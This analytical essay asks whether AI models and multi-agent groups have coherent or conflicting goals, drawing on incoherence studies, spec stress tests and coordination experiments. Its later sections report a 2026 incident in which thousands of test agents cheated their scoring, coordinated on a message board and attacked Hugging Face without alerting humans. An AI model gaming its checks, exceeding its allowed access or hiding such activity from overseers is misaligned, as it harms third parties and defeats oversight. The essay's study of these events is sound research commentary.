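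For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that nearly always succeeds gets a high score, because its rare failures are by definition inconsistent with what it usually does. With several tests, the score also depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that passes each of two tests half the time scores 0.5. A model that always passes the first and never passes the second scores 0, although it fails equally often overall.

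The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about a model's attitude to things like its own survival. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

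Model size predicted error-incoherence less well than length of reasoning did. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. Llama 3, one of the other families they tested, did not follow that trend on the general knowledge questions.

They also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Greater size improved what the networks had learned about where the lowest point was more than it improved their reliability in reaching it.

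In tests with o4-mini, averaging several attempts divided the variance by roughly the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. A system that acts in the world can seldom do this, because it usually can't go back and try again. Letting models reason more also made their errors slightly more consistent, except in Claude Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems' failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for wrong goals that developers reward by mistake. Training would make a model better at pursuing such a goal, and its error could become almost all bias.

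### What critics dispute

The word "incoherence" caused much of the argument. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the study defines the word technically but draws conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning. By that definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In the discussion that followed, one of the study's authors accepted this. Another wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. They revised the study's accompanying blog post.

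Critics also questioned whether bias is a sign of a wrong goal. A model that always makes the same mistake in long division has a large bias, but it may still be trying to get the right answer. The paper's answer is that a system which deceived people to pursue a hidden goal would consistently bring about an outcome we didn't want, and this would show up as bias. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a large bias is a sign of such a system.

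*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a further objection about the comparison of long and short attempts. It suggests that a short argument can make only a few of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for almost any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The critic accepts the correlation and doubts only that it is evidence about the models. This is a serious alternative explanation, because comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for how hard the question is but not for how many answers a long argument could support. It is harder to apply to the programming problems, where a model takes actions instead of choosing from a short list.

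The authors maintain that the link with length is extremely robust, but describe the link with size as complex. They also respond to the objection that companies are working hard to make models reliable over long tasks. They say companies are reducing the total error but not deliberately changing how much of it is bias and how much is variance. A model could therefore fail less often while its remaining failures became less alike.

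### Why variation is not evidence of conflict

None of this tells us whether a model's goals conflict, because error-incoherence can be higher in a system without conflict than in one with it. Suppose the owners of the two rooms described earlier each want their room at 20 degrees. In the first room, a heater and a cooler constantly work against each other, and the temperature stays at 22. The error is the same every day, so it is all bias and error-incoherence is 0. In the second room, which has one machine and an unsteady thermometer, the temperature varies around 20. The error is all variance, so error-incoherence is 1, although only one goal is at work.

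A language model's answers can vary without any internal conflict. The model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, and a different word early in its reasoning can lead to a different answer. Some goals even require randomness. A good rock, paper, scissors player varies her choices in order to win. Lee and colleagues also proved, for their model of subagents, that one cannot determine what parts a system has from the probabilities of its choices.

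Shea's kind of incoherence occurs within a single history of actions, while error-incoherence is measured across separate attempts. A coding assistant might add a safety check to a program, remove it to make the program faster, add it again and finally remove it. If it does this on all 30 attempts, the finished programs may be identical, with zero variance. Another assistant might add the check on 15 attempts and leave it out on the other 15. Its results would vary a great deal, even if it never undid its own work within an attempt.

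So we also have to decide whether the supposed agent is the trained network, which made all 30 attempts, or a single attempt from start to finish. The second assistant would be a coherent agent on any one attempt, even though we could not say how the network in general weighs safety against speed.

To help find the cause of the first assistant's reversals, a researcher could tell it that speed doesn't matter and run it again. This should remove the conflict between safety and speed, so the reversals should stop if they came from weighing one against the other. If they came from random slips in keeping track of the program, they should continue.

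The same confusion affects a survey that Hägele and colleagues include. One group of people ranked 60 entities, including animals, AI models, famous people and institutions, by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. But the second group had to consider both how well a single goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. A contributor to the discussion of RobertM's criticism notes that these can differ. Google has more projects than it did when it had ten employees, so one simple goal explains less of what it does, but its projects don't necessarily get in one another's way.

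### Written principles that pull against each other

Some developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how their model should behave. Its principles can conflict before any training begins. If one principle requires the model to be candid and another requires it to be encouraging, neither determines which should take priority when a user shares a bad business plan.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value ahead of another, and compared the responses of twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed most, they broke the specification between 5 and 13 times as often. The researchers attribute these violations to principles that contradict each other, wording that allows several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to distinguish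 better answers from worse ones.

Disagreement between models is therefore a useful guide to where a specification needs work, but it doesn't measure conflict inside any one model. If one model always put candour first and another always put encouragement first, they would disagree whenever the two conflicted, yet each would be coherent. The higher rate of violations may also be due more to the documents than to the models, because when two principles contradict each other, any answer breaks one of them.

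Zhang and colleagues also found that models from different families systematically favoured different values, even where their training had similar aims. This suggests that training often settles a trade-off that the specification leaves open, much as a voting procedure can give a court a consistent view that its judges do not share. Predicting what a model will do then requires knowing how it resolves the conflict, which can't be worked out from the specification.

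To find conflict within one model, we would need to test it on many scenarios that set the same two values, such as candour and encouragement, against each other to the same degree. If it favoured candour with business plans and encouragement with novels, it might still be following a stable rule that takes the subject into account. It would be stronger evidence of conflict if, during a long task, the model sacrificed encouragement for candour and later did the reverse, although nothing relevant had changed, and so lost what it had gained.

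### Whether a network has parts with interests

A mitochondrial gene has an interest of its own because it can reach the next generation in ways that the plant's nuclear genes can't. In an ordinary language model, no component can spread at the expense of the rest, because developers copy all of the numbers that make up the network or none of them. In this respect the network is more like a group of clones than like a genome. Rewarding several things at once doesn't give the components separate interests if developers add the rewards together, because training then changes every component to increase the same total.

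But an interest can also come from training. Suppose one stage of training produced a component that leads the model to agree with users, and a later stage produced another that leads it to correct them. Each component would tend to bring about a particular outcome, and the two outcomes would sometimes be incompatible. The components could then have a conflict of interest even though neither can copy itself.

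Such a component is hard to distinguish from one that merely has a function, as the heart does. If a component only produces an apology whenever certain words appear, we can describe what it does without saying it has a goal. It would be more reasonable to say a component has an interest if it pushed the model towards agreement in different ways depending on the situation, such as by praising a plan, leaving out a fault or changing the subject. Switching it off should then make the model less agreeable in all of those situations, including some that never came up in training.

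Mazeika and colleagues say that language models contain internal structures that they use to rank outcomes and make choices. If one such structure ranks the outcomes that matter to all of a model's goals, that would be a reason to treat the model as a single agent, because the structure would be the sort of mechanism that Shea thinks agents need. A component that promoted agreement would then be one influence on a common ranking. We would have a reason to treat it as a separate agent only if it also moved the model's behaviour away from what we would predict from that ranking.

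## Groups of AI agents working on one task

The parts are easier to identify in a group of AI agents than in a single network. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser and keeps working towards a goal without a person approving each step. A company can start a thousand copies of one model, each with its own instructions and record of what it has done. The copies are separate agents if each answers a different customer's email, but they may be more like one large agent if they exchange messages and divide up a job.

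*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) claims that a system of fairly simple agents can have a collective agency of its own. The paper defines an agent as something that acts towards an objective, represents how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. The definition assumes that the system has an objective, which we still need to establish for a group whose members may have different ones.

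### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs of group-level organisation in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see one another's guesses and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

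Agents that all reason alike do badly at this. Suppose the target is 83. If all ten guess 8, the total is 80, too low. If they all then guess 9, the total is 90, too high, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. They can succeed if three guess 9 and the other seven guess 8, so they have to respond differently to the same feedback.

Riedl tested three prompts on groups of agents running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 200 groups for each prompt. The plain prompt contained the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent an invented character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. All three prompts gave the agents the same goal of helping the group reach the number.

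Riedl measured synergy, the information that several things provide together but none provides alone. Suppose, for example, that a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and all four combinations of switch positions are equally common. You can tell whether the lamp is on if you know both positions, but knowing only one tells you nothing. Two thermometers in the same room are the opposite case, because either one gives the temperature and the other adds nothing.

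One of Riedl's tests measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's own guess predicts it. In a group of two, if the group's error fully predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question about the next round and neither agent's guess helps predict it, the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the two agents always guess alike and either guess fully predicts the answer, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A negative score can therefore come from agents that all do the same thing, so it doesn't mean that the agents are uncoordinated.

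With all three prompts, the groups scored higher overall than shuffled versions of the same records. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the 5 per cent significance threshold on this test, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for any one group is weak and the positive result depends on pooling hundreds of groups. A second test, on pairs of agents, found significant synergy in 37 per cent of groups with the plain prompt, 44 per cent of groups whose agents were given characters, and 18 per cent of groups whose agents were also told to think about one another.

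The third prompt was the only one with which the guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error. More of the groups given this prompt also contained agents with lasting differences, such as a tendency to guess higher or lower than the rest. But these groups did not find the number significantly more often. Neither synergy nor overlapping information alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl compares this to human teams, which need a common aim as well as different contributions.

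Among the other models, larger ones from Meta, Google and Alibaba solved the game in 51 to 75 per cent of groups, depending on the model and the prompt, and all three did better with characters than without. A small Meta model never got above 14 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, and Riedl reduced this by telling them to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering it more than once.

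### Synergy between opponents

Synergy is weak evidence of a shared goal, because opponents can produce it too. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both play at random, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the winner, but you can always work it out from both. The coins have the same synergy as the two light switches, even though every win for one player is a loss for the other.

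A group can also share a goal without coordinating well. Ten agents whose total is stuck between 80 and 90 still share the goal of reaching 83. Riedl describes the groups with the third prompt as integrated and directed at a goal, but the agents had the same goal with every prompt, and the prompts changed how they pursued it. No agent in the game can gain at another's expense, so the game can't test Okasha's condition. A better test would give some agents an incentive to reach a different total, then check whether the group still behaved as we would predict from a single goal.

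Public goods games set the players' interests against each other. Suppose four players have £10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each pound a player contributes pays 50p to every player, including her. If everyone contributes everything, they all end up with £20, but each would do better by keeping her own money. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) reports that language models trained to reason at length became free riders in such games. Someone who treated four free riders as one agent trying to earn as much as possible would wrongly expect them to contribute everything.

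### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents formed by accident. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another.

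In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), studied what happened next. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

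The agents mainly hoped to find out how OpenAI would score their attempts. They had already worked out how to produce the right data without doing the task, but they believed a second check would catch them. According to Wijk and colleagues, much of this effort went into getting past a check that OpenAI was not running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

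The agents divided up the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack itself and assigned participants to particular "lanes".

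The agents also developed rules for shared work. A file could have an owner, and other agents could ask for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file from a copy. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

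Few agents refused to take part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack. Most of the roughly 500 agents on the board that never took part were therefore probably inactive at the time rather than unwilling. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another carried on but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative and the first dropped it. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

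### Did the group want anything?

The simplest explanation, that many agents each wanted to pass their own tasks, accounts for a good deal of this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer, 25 as following an assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 as wanting to help the others. An agent could have several motives. A general method of cheating would work for every agent with an impossible task, so they had good reason to look for one together, even if each cared only about itself.

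But such agents would have had no reason to do some of the work. Many of the agents posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help the rest learn something about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that used the others' work without contributing, and noticed none.

This doesn't mean the agents had merged their goals into one. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for volunteers that had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off by two hours, and apparently gave in only after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. An agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give up its chance, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that had first proposed one kind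 of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged that the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its task.

These choices make sense if each agent valued the others' success, but less than its own. Suppose an experiment would lower a volunteer's chance of passing by 20 percentage points and raise the chances of 100 other agents by 1 point each. The others would gain one pass in total, on average. Let w be the weight an agent gives another's pass relative to its own, from 0 if it cares only about itself to 1 if it counts every pass equally. The agent accepts if w is greater than 0.2. An agent with only a 2 per cent chance of passing to begin with can lose no more than that, so it accepts if w is greater than 0.02 and is much easier to recruit.

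| What agents did | Each wants only its own pass | Each also gives some weight to others | All serve one group goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the search for information about scoring | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Shared discoveries of no use to themselves | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
| Held back when an experiment threatened their own task | Expected | Expected | Not expected |

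Treating the group as a single agent would still have helped someone defending Hugging Face. They could have predicted that an attacker who wanted to know about the scorer would concentrate on whichever approach looked most promising. The group did this, with the share of agents taking part rising from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them found a way in. The defender could also have predicted that blocking one agent wouldn't end the attack. But treating the group as a single agent doesn't tell us which agents will volunteer for an experiment that could leave them worse off. To predict that, we need to know what each agent stands to lose.

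The cooperation would also have stopped working if only the ten best attempts could pass, because each agent would then have had a reason to keep its discoveries to itself. Under the actual scoring, an agent lost nothing by sharing a method of cheating, since the method was just as useful after others had used it. The agents resembled a single agent partly because their separate tasks happened to make the same information valuable to all of them.

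The evidence has a serious weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model's readings contain mistakes and may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the classifications of motives, which the investigators did not have time to check in detail.

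### Goals that come from delegation

Delegation can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them at the start. OpenAI told each agent to break into a practice program, but by the third day some agents were working on little besides recruiting volunteers or predicting when the agents' computers would restart, which OpenAI had not told any of them to do. Miehling and colleagues' definition allows for this, because it requires an agent to choose its own means but not its own ends. A task that one agent delegates as a means can therefore become the end of the agent that receives it.

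Agents can then keep pursuing the new goal after the reason for it is gone. The coordinator that gave out so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the practice programs. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest, but by then hundreds of others were pursuing the attack for their own reasons. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar failure in their discussion of subsystems, where a part builds stairs at the expense of the house.

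This supports a modest version of the claim, that delegation creates new intermediate goals. Nearly all of the delegated work was meant to help agents pass their tasks by cheating, so the incident gives little support to a stronger version, that the group acquired an ultimate goal that none of its members had.

If a group of AI agents had a goal of its own, we would have to ask who is responsible for what it does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with group agents such as companies. Both can pursue goals without being human, so they raise similar questions about responsibility and rights. List tentatively argues that some AI systems, like some companies, could qualify as responsible agents. He also thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone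 else has taken on the liability.

The AI agents on the message board formed a group, but the group was less like a single agent than a company is. A company has lasting procedures for settling what it is committed to, which List and Pettit regard as essential to group agency. The board's holds and vetoes bound only the agents that chose to respect them. The investigators' AI readers identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack. All eleven had stopped running by early on 12 July, less than four days after the first message, which left nothing that could have answered for the group's decisions.

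### Why copies can have conflicting interests

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. We might compare them to a clonal group, but only as an analogy. Clones have the same evolutionary interest because any of them can pass on the same genes. Copies of a model share a network, but what each copy tries to do also depends on its instructions. If one copy negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, the first will try to lower the price and the second will try to raise it.

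Copies with different information may disagree only about the facts, like the three judges, but information can also change what a copy has to lose. In July, an agent that had already seen the answer to its task believed that the scorer would disqualify it, so it had less reason to protect its own attempt than an identical copy that had not seen the answer.

Training can set copies against each other too. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding an attempt makes the model more likely to repeat the actions it took in that attempt. If one copy gives up its own task to help another pass, the reward for passing reinforces the second copy's actions but not the first copy's decision to help. The analogy with clones fails here too, because when an animal helps its clone reproduce, the offspring inherit the genes that led the animal to help, so helping can spread.

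Some training methods penalise a copy of a model for helping other copies. One widely used method compares each attempt's score with the average of several attempts at the same task. If one copy out of four passes, its score is 1 and the average is 0.25, so its advantage is 0.75. If it helps a second copy pass, the average rises to 0.5 and its advantage falls to 0.5, so training favours a copy that keeps the answer to itself. Developers can remove this conflict by giving every copy the same reward for the group's result, much as sharing reproduction equally removes competition within a group of animals.

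The agents in July helped one another more than we would expect from individual rewards alone. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with others in certain cases. That might explain why they so readily accepted requests from strangers on the board, but the investigation did not cover how the models had been trained.
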